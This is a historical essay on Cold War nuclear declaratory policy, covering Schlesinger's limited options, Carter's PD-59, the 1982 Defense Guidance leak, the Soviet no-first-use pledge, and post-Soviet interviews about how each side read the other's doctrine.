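The best argument for publishing the doctrine was that a president needs a threat he might be willing to carry out. Schlesinger wrote that he found it hard to believe the United States would destroy Soviet cities in response to a limited attack on military targets, so an enemy might doubt it too. The response had to bear some relation to the attack. Reassuring allies was a large part of the case. They had worried for over a decade that no president would trade New York for Hamburg, but a strike with a handful of weapons seemed like something he might order. The plan could also frighten them, because some Europeans suspected that a separate category of regional options would let the Americans fight a nuclear war in Europe while the United States stayed out of it. Kissinger expected the allies to overcome this suspicion in time.

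Schlesinger also made a moral argument, asking whether it was right to threaten the Soviet people with mass death for something their leaders had done. Kissinger privately told officials in August 1973 that having no option except killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality".

Critics replied that a president with smaller nuclear options might use them. Schlesinger answered that no one could reduce the civilian damage from a large nuclear exchange enough to tempt "any sane leader" into one. That was true of large exchanges, but his critics feared the small strikes he was proposing. His stronger answer was that he was also improving conventional forces so that NATO would need nuclear weapons less.

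The critics' fear depended on how many people a limited attack would kill. In September 1974 Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on American missile silos would kill an estimated 800,000 Americans. Scientists who reviewed the Pentagon's calculations objected to its assumptions about the weapons and the fallout, and the Pentagon's revised estimates ran into the millions. The original figure had made limited nuclear war seem like a distinct category between conventional war and the destruction of the country. With deaths in the millions, it was harder to see how either government would recognise an attack as limited while it was happening.

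Other critics suspected a disguised first-strike programme. The Federation of American Scientists, supported by Morton Halperin, a former member of Kissinger's staff, and four other specialists, called the change "fundamental and far-reaching", while the government called it evolution. The federation's newsletter argued that both sides should give up land-based missiles, which would remove the targets that made counterforce tempting. Schlesinger replied that if the nuclear balance was so stable that differences in weapons did not matter, his changes could do no harm, and if differences did matter, the United States had to answer the Soviet build-up.

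This was clever but did not remove the main worry. Even if a country's submarines are safe, its leaders may be tempted in a crisis to launch vulnerable land-based missiles before they lose them. Schlesinger knew this, because it was roughly what he feared from 7,000 Soviet warheads. If Washington could not accept that force even though it had submarines, then accurate American warheads would alarm Moscow even though it had submarines too.

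He also said that changes in targeting were "quite separable" from the size of the force and required no major new weapons. In June 1972, as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, he had told a closed meeting that limited strikes would require missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened targets. The two statements are compatible, since a force can become more accurate without growing, and in 1974 he openly asked for research on accuracy. But his critics were right to suspect that he wanted to improve counterforce weapons as well as targeting plans.

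### The new SIOP and the work left undone

Kissinger had told Nixon that the first limited options would be ready for his approval within three months. The April guidance, however, specified targets for the major and selected attacks in detail but covered the limited ones only in general terms. Burr suggests that officials found it difficult to devise plausible examples. SIOP-5 took effect early in 1976, after roughly the 24 months that planners had predicted. By then Nixon had resigned and President Ford had dismissed Schlesinger.

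President Carter asked about limited options soon after taking office in 1977. Harold Brown, his secretary of defence, reported in August that the tasks Nixon had set for crisis management, public statements, political advice to planners and presidential review had "never all been completely satisfied". Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was blunter in *Secretary Brown’s Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, which he sent to Carter. He wrote that the exercises NSDM-242 called for "never took place", and that the procedure for ordering a limited strike was not very realistic because Soviet doctrine favoured attacking command posts at the start of a war. In his view, the country had a doctrine with "only part of the capability to implement it".

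Brown's papers included a list of approved limited options that American forces could carry out, so Carter had choices that Nixon had lacked in 1969. But the United States still lacked the means to use them as the theory required. A president needed to stay alive and in contact with his forces, and with Moscow, through days of nuclear fighting, and his advisers needed to have practised with him. The 1969 study had already found the command centres inadequate for this. Hardening headquarters and rehearsing officials took years and money, so Schlesinger could describe small strikes in a speech before a president could manage them in a war.

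The Joint Chiefs advised keeping the policy, and so did Brown for the time being. His staff thought it might be impossible to know whether limited strikes would influence Soviet actions in a war, but argued that so much was at stake that even a low chance justified the attempt "in the absence of clearly better approaches". This is the most defensible case for limited options, and it is more modest than Schlesinger's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argues that every later administration accepted the direction set in 1974. That shows the idea persuaded American officials, but its effect on Soviet officials is harder to establish.

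### Moscow's answer, 1974 to 1976

The Soviet press attacked Schlesinger as an enemy of détente, the relaxation of tension that Nixon and Brezhnev were pursuing. Mikhail Milshtein, a retired general, and Lev Semeiko, a colonel, published the most considered reply in November 1974, in the journal of the Soviet institute that studied the United States. They understood the doctrine well enough to summarise it, and argued that nobody could keep a nuclear war within agreed limits. They thought talk of limits made such a war seem acceptable. Khrushchev had said much the same about McNamara's proposal in 1962.

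In *Selective Nuclear Options in American and Soviet Strategic Policy* (1976), Benjamin Lambeth of the RAND Corporation found little interest among Soviet military writers in fighting a strategic war by degrees. They expected to strike on a large scale, and before the enemy if they could. Lambeth thought Soviet leaders might still act differently, since they might improvise in a crisis and their new missiles could be fired selectively. The CIA had reached a similar view in August 1974. It expected Moscow to develop ways of fighting limited nuclear war in Europe or against China, but thought it less likely to adopt the idea for strikes between the American and Soviet homelands.

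Soviet officials had a reason to reject the doctrine in public whatever they thought in private. If using any American nuclear weapon would bring general war, the United States could not risk using one to save Western Europe. Soviet officials would have given up that advantage by agreeing that small strikes could stay small. (Schlesinger himself later argued that Soviet disbelief in limited war had helped to deter Moscow.) So the articles show that the message arrived and that Soviet experts understood it, but not whether Soviet leaders believed it.

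Schlesinger's announcement had little apparent effect on Soviet weapons programmes. In 1973, before the announcement, the Soviet Union was already flight-testing the missiles that worried him, and it began deploying them in the mid-1970s despite his warning.

The working group had thought the new doctrine might either sour the SALT talks or make Moscow bargain harder to head off new American weapons. Neither clearly happened. In July 1974 the two governments cut the ABM Treaty's limit on missile defence sites from two each to one. In November Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Those ceilings left room for all the Soviet missiles Schlesinger had called impermissible. Equal numbers matched the "essential equivalence" he had demanded in March, but Congress had pressed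 for equality since 1972, before the public had heard of limited nuclear options. The talks then stalled, mainly over American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber.

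## 1977 to 1983: the countervailing strategy and the Soviet no-first-use pledge

On 18 January 1977, two days before Jimmy Carter became president, Leonid Brezhnev spoke in Tula. Some American analysts were claiming that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority so that it could fight and win a nuclear war. Brezhnev called it absurd to accuse his country of "going further than is sufficient for defense", as translated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* (1988). He also explicitly denied, for the first time, that it sought superiority.

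Over the next six years the American and Soviet governments each made statements for the other to read, but both mostly disregarded them and studied what the other had written for its own officials and officers.

### How Washington read the Tula speech

Brezhnev had been moving towards this position for years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*. In 1969 Soviet negotiators at the SALT talks said that starting a nuclear war would be suicide. In 1971 Brezhnev dropped his earlier calls to preserve Soviet superiority, and in 1974 he said that the existing stockpiles could destroy everything living on earth several times over.

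American doves thought he meant it, partly because Soviet officers had resisted the new line between 1974 and 1977. The officers would have had little reason to resist it if it were only propaganda for foreigners. Hawks pointed to military manuals that stressed surprise and victory, and to the seven new types of intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union had developed since 1965, when the United States had developed only one. The doves answered that manuals have to keep up morale, so the military could hardly use them to tell soldiers that the war was unwinnable.

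The Carter administration mostly believed the manuals. In August 1977 Carter ordered a study of nuclear targeting, which Leon Sloss, a former State Department official, led for Defence Secretary Harold Brown. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) includes the summary of Sloss's November 1978 report. His group concluded that the Soviets had a concept of victory "even in nuclear war", meaning that enough Soviet forces would survive to dominate the post-war world.

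The earlier threshold for deterrence, *G*/(*G* + *L*), assumes that the enemy loses something (*L*) if Washington carries out its threat. For a leader who expects to come out of a nuclear war ahead, *L* is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values some territory at 10, or at 5 if he must first fight and win a nuclear war to get it. He gains either way, so he will attack even if he is certain that Washington will carry out its threat. Schlesinger had worried about whether Moscow would believe American threats. If Sloss's group was right, the United States also had to change what Soviet leaders expected from the war itself.

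Carter's advisers did not all accept this. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, agreed that the real deterrent to Soviet leaders was the threat to their population. Brown disagreed. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, later warned that Washington might be giving Soviet military literature too much weight. He noted that Soviet analysts who read American military writing in the same way could easily conclude that the United States believed in winning too. Studies published since the Cold War have tended to support him.

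### Presidential Directive 59

Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980, replacing NSDM-242, Nixon's order on limited options. The Office of the Historian has published all but one line of the text as *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*. Carter wanted forces that would convince any adversary that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory". If deterrence failed, the United States had to be "capable of fighting successfully", so that the attacker failed to achieve its war aims and lost more than it gained. Brown called this the countervailing strategy.

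Under the directive, a president could aim most of the first response at "military and control targets". These included nuclear forces, the military command and communications network, conventional armies (including those on the move), and industry that directly supported the fighting. Carter ordered separate options for attacking the Soviet political control system and general industry, which a president could use at once or withhold for a long time. He also wanted a larger reserve of the weapons most likely to survive.

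The argument for threatening the leadership is that a ruler who could accept the deaths of millions of citizens might not accept the loss of his own power. But a government that wants to end a nuclear war by bargaining needs someone alive in Moscow who can order a ceasefire and get his forces to obey. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be there to turn off the war. Carter's advisers had a partial answer, which was that a president could spare the political leaders at first. But the military command network was on the ordinary target list, so surviving leaders might lose contact with their missile crews and be unable to stop them.

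Shulman worried that news of these targets would make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable. Leaders who fear losing control in the first minutes of a war have a reason to launch earlier. The American government had reacted similarly to its own vulnerability. Carter told planners to prepare an option to launch as soon as radars and satellites reported an attack, especially for land-based missiles that a Soviet strike might destroy, but not to rely on it. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, and Jasper Welch, an Air Force general, had objected that the option was "operationally a very dangerous thing", but Brown wanted it and it stayed in.

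Odom expected a nuclear war to be slow. He thought leaders would soon see how scarce their weapons were and spend "days and weeks" searching for worthwhile targets. In his model, which officials called "look-shoot-look", American forces would find a target, strike it, check the damage and decide again. Brown had recently tried something like it in an exercise, "chasing" conventional armies in Eastern Europe and Korea with strategic weapons.

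### How the directive became public

PD-59 was top secret, but its drafters expected the administration to refer to it in public. *Nuclear Employment PD* (Odom and Welch, 1980), a memorandum drafted for Brzezinski to send to Carter in May, listed reasons for signing. Brown could refer to the directive in statements "intended to complicate Soviet planning", and could use it to persuade Moscow and the allies that a crisis would not force Washington to choose between cataclysm and surrender. The directive might also blunt criticism at home in an election year.

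The strategy was already public when Carter signed the directive. Brown had named and explained it in his annual report of January 1979, and the Department of Defense included a section headed "Deterrence: The Countervailing Strategy" in the next one, six months before the signing. In June 1980 Brown briefed NATO ministers at Bodø, Norway. He planned to tell the allied governments about the directive in late August and then announce it publicly.

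The newspapers were quicker, with the first story appearing in the *Boston Globe* on 3 August, according to the National Security Archive. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* soon followed. They correctly reported that Carter wanted to be able to fight a prolonged but limited nuclear war, give priority to military and leadership targets, and find new targets once the war had started, but the launch-on-warning option did not leak. The stories wrongly implied that American planners had previously aimed mainly at cities.

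Carter sent copies of the directive only to Brown and the vice president. Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance as secretary of state, learned of it from the press, and for some days he knew about as much as Soviet diplomats who read American newspapers.

Brown now had to explain the strategy quickly. On 8 August he sent NATO's defence ministers a note, quoted at length in NZPA's news report *U.S. tries to calm N-strategy worries*. It said that the strategy was not "a major break with past policies" and that a nuclear war would be "an unimaginable catastrophe". On 20 August he made the full public case in a speech to the Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, *The objective of US strategic forces* (Brown, 1980). An American embassy issued the speech as a press release two days later, so he was addressing foreign readers as well as officers.

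| Subject | The directive | Brown in August 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Replaces NSDM-242 | "Not new", the result of "evolutionary change" |
| Victory | Soviet Union cannot win; American forces "capable of fighting successfully" | Soviet Union cannot win; no claim that the United States could |
| Keeping a war limited | Attacks in sequence, a large reserve, bargaining for good terms | A limited strike would probably escalate |
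| Targets | Main weight of the first response on military and control targets | Military targets as well as cities and industry, as before |
| Soviet leaders | Separate attack options against the political control system, immediate or delayed | Political and military control is among the things Soviet leaders value most, and they could lose it |
| Launch on warning | An option, though not one to rely on | Omitted |
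| Other countries | Attack options for Cuba, Vietnam and North Korea | Omitted |

Brown told Moscow the directive's main point, that the Soviet Union could not win at any level of nuclear war. He softened the parts about how the United States would fight and left out the option that would have alarmed a Soviet general most. His public warning about escalation matched the view he held inside the government, but Odom had drafted much of the directive on the opposite assumption. Part of the difference between the speech and the directive therefore came from a disagreement between the two men.

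The explanation soon became harder to defend. On 20 August, Brown had traced the strategy back to NSDM-242. Six days later, in *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that he had made the third major revision of American strategy since the Second World War. Brzezinski called PD-59 "fundamentally different" from NSDM-242, which he described as a "misconceived document" that had merely exaggerated the flaws of the old war plan. He suggested that Carter might want public credit. A State Department official warned Muskie that there would be "hell to pay with our allies" if the administration presented PD-59 as a war-fighting doctrine.

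The war plan matched neither account. According to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020), the planners at Omaha worked without reference to guidance from Carter and later Reagan on limited options and sparing cities. Pentagon civilians gained some control over the planners only in the mid-1980s. Someone who read PD-59 in full would have learned what the president wanted, but not what his forces would do if he ordered an attack.

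### Moscow's reaction

The Soviet press attacked the directive within days, accusing Washington of trying to make nuclear war seem acceptable and of preparing to strike first. Later in August Mikhail Milshtein, the retired general who had answered Schlesinger, told the *New York Times* that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet aims and that nobody could win a nuclear war.

Milshtein contradicted the premise of PD-59. If he was right, Carter had worked hard to dissuade Soviet leaders from a belief they did not hold. But Soviet officials would have said the same if they did hold it, so Milshtein's interview was unlikely to change minds in Washington.

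The Soviet attacks began before Brown spoke at Newport, so they were responding to the newspapers' version of the policy. David Gompert, a State Department official, wondered whether Moscow would have reacted differently if the government had introduced the policy in a more "responsible" way. The reaction might have been a little different, but the Soviet press had also condemned McNamara and Schlesinger, who both chose to announce their doctrines. The Christian Science Monitor's *The 'new' nuclear doctrine*, an editorial on the Newport speech, suggested that any self-respecting Soviet strategist already knew that the Americans aimed at military targets, and that Brown was offering "more news to the American public than to the Kremlin".

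### "Must prevail": the leak of 1982

In October 1981 President Reagan replaced PD-59 with a secret directive that went further. Carter had wanted to make sure that the Soviet Union could not win, but the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 13* stated that if a nuclear attack came, the United States and its allies "must prevail".

In a radio address in April 1982, Reagan said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. On 30 May, however, the *New York Times* described the Pentagon's new Defense Guidance, a secret paper that told the armed services what to plan and buy for 1984 to 1988. According to the newspaper, the guidance required American nuclear forces to be able to prevail even in a long war and make Moscow seek peace on terms favourable to the United States. The plans also included strikes to disable the Soviet political and military leadership.

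The Defense Guidance was an internal document for American officers and budget officials, not a message to Moscow. The administration had nothing obvious to gain from the publicity, because a large movement in the United States and Europe was campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, replied that the government did not think nuclear war was winnable, but that no defence secretary could plan to lose one. That was a fair point about his job, but a Soviet reader who compared the leaked paper with Reagan's radio address would reasonably have taken the paper as the better guide to American plans. Reagan's directive, declassified in 2011, shows that the newspaper reported the language accurately.

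The leak was a less reliable guide to what American forces could do. Odom later wrote that Reagan's directive kept the general thrust of PD-59 "with less comprehension of what was needed", and that little of consequence followed. Moscow learned from the leak how Reagan's officials hoped a nuclear war would end, but those officials lacked much of the equipment needed to control a long one.

### The pledge of June 1982

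On 15 June 1982, about two weeks after the *New York Times* story, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the United Nations a message from Brezhnev promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge took effect at once and did not depend on other countries doing the same, though Brezhnev invited them to. The timing made a useful contrast with the leak, but the leak probably did not cause the pledge, because the Soviet government and its allies had already proposed a mutual promise of this kind in 1976.

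Most Western governments discounted the pledge because an honest Soviet government and a bluffing one would both have gained from making it. The Soviet Union and its allies had more tanks and troops in Europe than NATO. If NATO had made the same promise, it would have given up its threat to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war it was losing, while Moscow kept its larger army.

Soviet theory gave Western officials another reason to doubt the pledge. Soviet writers divided military doctrine into a political side, which the Communist Party set, and a military-technical side, which covered how the forces would fight. A 1971 handbook called the doctrine offensive. From 1981 official books called it defensive, but a 1987 text for officers explained that this applied only to the political side. Once a war began, officers were still supposed to attack. A Western official could therefore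 believe the 1982 pledge was sincere on the political side and still expect it not to change the war plan.

Soviet forces showed little sign of change after the pledge. Gural's *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* cites Weinberger's objection that Moscow had been deploying SS-20 missiles, which carried several warheads each and could reach Western Europe. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that Soviet plans for a war in central Europe included trying to strike before NATO could use its own nuclear weapons. American officials told a congressional panel in 1988 that Soviet preparations for war had not changed since the pledge. East German records that became available after the Cold War showed the Soviet military still practicing first use.

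Weinberger's argument about the SS-20 was weaker than it seemed, because the missile was carried on a truck and was hard to find. It could therefore survive an attack and strike back, which is what a country needs if it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The stronger objection was that the Soviet Union kept deploying more SS-20s than retaliation seemed to require.

### What would have made it believable

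Gural suggests that a government could support such a pledge by scrapping its land-based intercontinental missiles, or at least taking them off high alert, and relying on submarines. This would have addressed American fears of a surprise attack on missile silos. Western Europeans were more worried about a war that began with tanks, so changes to Soviet forces in Europe would have been more convincing to them. The Soviet Union could have moved nuclear launchers and warhead stores back from the front and thinned out the tank armies in East Germany. It could also have held exercises in which its commanders responded only after absorbing a NATO nuclear strike.

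Western intelligence could have observed much of this. Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, wrote in *Pravda* in July 1982 that the pledge would mean stricter training and control, to stop a conflict from turning nuclear. Some of that might have been visible in exercises. Each change would also have been a much greater burden than a speech for a government that was planning to break its promise.

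The changes would have carried military risks even for an honest government. A Soviet general who gave up any chance of pre-empting would have had to wait while NATO fired at his armies. He could have believed in the pledge and still wanted the option to pre-empt. The unchanged plans therefore do not prove that Brezhnev was lying, but they do show that Western governments were right not to rely on his promise in a war.

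### Announced doctrine and leaked doctrine

In these years both governments generally gave more weight to what the other wrote for its own use than to what it announced. A government chooses what to announce, when and to whom, while a leaked order was written for subordinates to carry out, usually with no reason to deceive them. American officials trusted Soviet manuals over Brezhnev's public statements, although the manuals were openly on sale. The Soviet press reacted to the newspaper accounts of PD-59, and Brown's reassurances at Newport did not soften its attacks.

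The preference is reasonable, but leaks are less reliable than they seem. The leaked version of PD-59 omitted launch on warning, and the war plan did not follow the directive anyway. Leaks can also be deliberate. Carter's aides had wanted to use PD-59 to complicate Soviet planning, and the White House briefed important reporters once the story was out. A suspicious Soviet analyst could have concluded that the affair was staged. The 1982 leak was better evidence because it seems to have been unplanned and it embarrassed the administration.

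In all these cases the public statement was reassuring and the other text was alarming, so both governments may simply have believed the worst. Testing that would require a reassuring leak, such as a secret paper in which Brown doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited. Soviet planners might well have dismissed such a paper as one man's opinion or a forgery.

Soviet leaders also looked for evidence that did not depend on American statements. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. By 1983 its officers abroad had instructions to report details such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood banks.

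## 1989 to 2009: what Soviet officers said about American doctrine

As the Cold War ended, the American analyst John Hines interviewed retired Soviet officers and officials in Moscow about how they had seen American intentions. Hines had trained as a Soviet specialist and spent about nine years among the Washington analysts who argued over Soviet aims in the 1980s. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, sponsored the work through the contractor BDM. The resulting study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), has one volume of analysis and one of interview records. The National Security Archive published both in September 2009, with light government redactions. Hines also used the interviews for his University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995).

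### The interviews and the question list

The records cover 22 Soviet participants and seven Americans. The Soviet group included General Staff officers, commanders from the Strategic Rocket Forces, missile designers, military analysts and Communist Party officials. Hines's dated talks with them run from January 1990 to December 1994. He interviewed the Americans, including Schlesinger, Brown and Brzezinski, in the last three months of 1991.

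General Andrian Danilevich gave him the fullest account. Danilevich had served on the General Staff for 26 years and directed a secret three-volume work on Soviet strategy. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, gave two interviews and killed himself about six months after the second. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief from 1977 to 1984, agreed to talk but died before he could.

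Hines and colleagues preferred to tape the conversations, but many Soviet participants disliked tape recorders, especially in 1989 and 1990, when several still doubted that the Cold War was over. Some records are therefore based on notes, and others on summaries the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. Hines tried to see people alone, so that they would not hold back in front of colleagues or settle on a common answer. He interviewed the best-informed participants several times over three or four years.

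He worked from a list of 33 questions, dated 8 February 1990, including whether Soviet leaders had accepted mutual assured destruction, whether they had ever considered a first strike, and how they would have answered a small American nuclear attack. The only question directly about American declarations was which "weapons programs, technological developments and doctrinal statements" had looked most threatening. The list named the Pershing II missile but no American speech or directive. None of his 11 questions for the Americans was about what they had hoped Moscow would learn from their public statements.

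The study therefore cannot show directly how Soviet readers interpreted McNamara's Ann Arbor speech, which in any case came three years before the period the study covers. But the conversations often went beyond the topics on the list, and American doctrine came up in several of them.

### Missile silos as evidence of a first strike

Nearly all the Soviet interviewees told Hines they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike, although Washington had said for decades that its strategy rested on deterrence. Most of their reasons concerned weapons, including accurate missiles with several warheads, the large stock of small nuclear weapons in Europe, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles of the early 1980s, which could hit Soviet command posts with little warning. Many also had the German surprise attack of June 1941 in mind.

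The most revealing reason concerned American missile silos. Vitalii Tsygichko, an analyst who worked for Soviet military intelligence, described tests at Semipalatinsk between 1964 and 1966 in which Soviet engineers put real missiles in real silos and set off large conventional charges in the ground nearby to imitate nuclear explosions. They counted a missile as destroyed if nobody could launch it within hours, so a jammed door or a disturbed guidance system was enough. By that standard, silos were very vulnerable. In some soils, a shock from a kilometre away could push a whole silo three metres out of the ground. One warhead would usually disable two silos less than two kilometres apart.

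The Soviet generals assumed that American scientists had run similar tests and reached the same result. They then saw in satellite photographs that American silos had fairly light overhead cover and stood close to one another and to their launch control centres. They reasoned that a government that knew how vulnerable such silos were would surely have protected them better if it meant to fire only after absorbing an attack, and concluded that the Americans planned to fire first. For the next two decades, Soviet officials routinely called American land-based missiles "first-strike weapons" in their own papers and meetings.

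American planners instead wanted damage to Soviet silos that their satellites could see, such as a demolished door, and they thought explosions in the air did this best. By that standard, American silos looked stronger than they did to Tsygichko. In the late 1960s, they could also withstand about ten times as much pressure as Soviet silos, according to Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Party's defence industry department.

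The size of the mistake depends on how often a government with no first-strike plan would build lightly protected silos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Soviet analyst began by thinking an American first-strike plan as likely as not, and that any government with such a plan would build these silos. If only one in ten governments without a plan would also build them, the photographs raise the estimate to 91%. If nine in ten would, because they thought the silos strong enough, it rises only to 53%. The Soviet generals assumed that few governments without a plan would build them, and didn't check whether the Americans measured damage as they did.

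They were probably also reasoning from their own experience in Moscow, where weak silos and a wish to fire first had sometimes gone together. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister from 1967 to 1976, resisted spending on stronger silos, and several interviewees thought that he really favoured striking first.

The Soviet conclusion did have some basis, however. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines that it also rested on direct intelligence about the American war plan, and that this intelligence showed the United States intended to launch if it saw strong signs of a coming attack. The SIOP did contain pre-emptive options. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, suggest that Soviet generals who had seen the plan itself might have stayed worried. Surikov's claim rests on his word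 alone, but if he was right, Soviet leaders knew that McNamara's public account of a purely retaliatory force was incomplete.

Some interviewees had not expected an attack soon. The missile designer Iurii Mozzhorin recalled that by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had enough missiles that it did not expect one. Akhromeev denied that the General Staff had thought war was imminent in the early 1980s, but General Gelii Batenin, who worked for him, said he could remember no tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis.

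### Doctrine that reassured nobody

Two of the Soviet reasons for suspecting a first strike concerned doctrine. They were the American refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and PD-59. Soviet leaders understood from press accounts that PD-59 put them and their command posts at risk, but they took it for a plan to kill them in a surprise attack.

Hines writes, citing the American interviews, that officials leaked the gist of PD-59 to tell Soviet leaders that the United States was targeting what they were thought to value most: their personal power, the Soviet state and their hold on Eastern Europe. Marshall said Politburo members were in fact far down the target list. The threat was to retaliate, so the Soviet leaders were roughly right about the targets but wrong about when the United States would strike them. The claim that the leak was deliberate may partly reflect hindsight,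 since Brown had planned to brief the allies before any announcement.

Translation made American reassurances less effective. Soviet translators rendered "deterrence" in American speeches as *ustrashenie*, which means frightening someone, but used *sderzhivanie*, or restraint, for the Soviet Union's own deterrence. An American speech meant to calm Moscow could therefore read as a boast about terrorising Soviet readers. Hines thinks such speeches often angered them, though he gives no example. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the Strategic Rocket Forces' research institute, said Soviet military experts avoided both words for their own policy and spoke of "not allowing" the United States to believe that it could strike with impunity.

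American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet doctrine, which their reports described as "war-fighting". Russian had no such term, and some translators used it for *voina*, the ordinary word for war. A senior American strategist admitted to Hines that he and others had found the picture of tough Soviet planners useful for embarrassing colleagues who relied on deterrence alone.

### What Soviet studies said about winning

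Carter's advisers wrote PD-59 partly because they thought Soviet planners believed some form of nuclear victory was possible. The interviewees described Soviet leaders who had good reason to doubt that.

- In June 1968 Mozzhorin presented his institute's calculations to a Defence Ministry council that included Grechko. They showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.
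- In 1972 the General Staff showed Brezhnev the results of a simulated American first strike, which killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. An officer then gave him a button and asked him to order retaliation. Danilevich, who was there, remembered Brezhnev turning pale and asking Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?"
- Models from the early 1970s found that using even 2% of the available weapons in a European battle would halt all operations for about two days.
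- By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons in Europe would be catastrophic and would hinder its own offensive.

If these memories are right, PD-59 was meant to persuade Soviet leaders of something their own experts had already told them. Tsygichko called the official line that socialism would survive and win "theoretical", and the Party needed it for ideological reasons.

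American analysts had some reason to take the line seriously. According to Danilevich, the authorities never circulated the 1972 results, and later models assumed that more warheads would fail or miss, which made the damage look bearable. He admitted that officers accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s. The Soviet government also built shelters and stored food for the period after a war. When the General Staff reported that small nuclear weapons had little military use, the Central Committee rejected the finding and ordered new small weapons. Officials in Washington could see the weapons in satellite images but could not have seen the report.

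### Ogarkov's public posture and the private studies

Officially, the Soviet Union would answer any nuclear attack, however small, with everything it had. In Virginia on 6 August 1993, Hines asked Batenin whether the General Staff would have considered a selective reply if NATO had used only about ten weapons, and Batenin explained one reason for the official position.

Batenin answered that Soviet forces would have found it hard enough to launch a large strike in time, and he doubted that they would have tried to limit it. Ogarkov opposed limited nuclear war because he thought it would benefit NATO, whose leaders would be more willing to start such a war if they believed that Moscow might fight one. He also thought that any nuclear use would almost certainly grow into massive use. He therefore upheld the posture that massive use was undesirable but unavoidable once anyone had fired a nuclear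 weapon. Akhromeev, his deputy, was "more open to at least considering situations where selected strikes might be made".

Meanwhile the General Staff was studying such strikes. From 1976 its planners included a phase of limited nuclear strikes in their picture of a major war, and from 1978 they debated how to answer small American attacks in Europe. If the Americans fired 20 weapons, Soviet forces might reply with 15 to calm things down or 30 to raise the pressure. The planners thought it would be best to fire an equal number at similar targets. Danilevich described one package of six missiles for Europe and two for the United States, which would have ensured that a small nuclear war reached American territory. The officers who knew these plans best did not know whether they would work.

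Batenin thought Ogarkov really did expect escalation, so Ogarkov's posture was partly sincere. But it also hid that the decision was still open. Hines asked Kataev what Brezhnev's inner circle would have done if three American warheads had struck remote military sites in Siberia and the Soviet Far East. Kataev had worked with these men for years and had just recited the official line about a full response. He stood up, paused for a long time and said, "I just don't know."

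Like McNamara in the 1960s, Ogarkov upheld a blunter threat than the one his planners were working on, whereas Schlesinger upheld a less blunt threat than his planners were working on.

Already in 1978, the American analyst Stanley Sienkiewicz argued that Soviet talk of inevitable escalation was meant to convince Washington that it could gain nothing from limited strikes. Analysts could not confirm this from the statements alone, because an officer who truly expected escalation would have said the same things.

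The private studies are also the clearest sign in the interviews that an American declaration changed something in Moscow. Hines writes that the General Staff began looking into limited options, "seemingly against its own instincts", because Americans, especially Schlesinger, kept discussing them publicly. He cites no interview for this, and he dates the start to the early 1970s, although Schlesinger's announcement came in January 1974 and most of the specific studies date from 1976 or later. The claim is plausible but depends heavily on Hines's own judgment. By 1982, in his account, the General Staff seems to have accepted limited strikes for a war in Europe, but not between the Soviet and American homelands. Kataev said the leadership never accepted them at all.

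### Schlesinger's argument from disbelief

Schlesinger told Hines on 29 October 1991 that in the early 1970s he had mainly worried that the Soviets increasingly believed Washington would defend Europe with its battlefield nuclear weapons but not with its long-range missiles. He had talked publicly about limited options, and backed away from mutual assured destruction, to link the two kinds of weapon again.

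He hoped Moscow would keep a nuclear war small if the United States did, but he argued that the doctrine would deter Soviet leaders even if they thought this was impossible. Leaders who thought small strikes would stay small had to expect one, because an American president could order it without risking general war, while those who thought small strikes would grow into general war had to fear a catastrophe as soon as the first American missile landed.

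In the earlier invented example, the threat of a small American strike deterred Moscow only if Moscow put the chance of one above about 17%, but for an all-out attack 1% was enough. For a leader who was certain that a small strike would escalate to an all-out attack, 1% would be enough for a small strike too. So if the chance of an American strike stays the same, disbelief that a nuclear war can stay limited makes the threat of a small strike far more frightening.

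A Soviet leader who was sure that one American missile would lead to general war might assume that the Americans knew this too and would not order a small strike, because it would be suicide. The doctrine would then be no more believable than massive retaliation. Schlesinger's argument works only if Moscow thinks both that small strikes cannot stay small and that Washington believes they can, or is reckless enough to try.

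No public Soviet reaction could have counted against Schlesinger's argument. If Moscow had accepted the idea of limited war, he could have said that his message had worked. When the Soviet press rejected the idea, he could say that the Soviets were deterred because they doubted a war could stay limited. The absence of a Soviet attack on Western Europe also proves little, because the interviewees said they had never planned to start a war.

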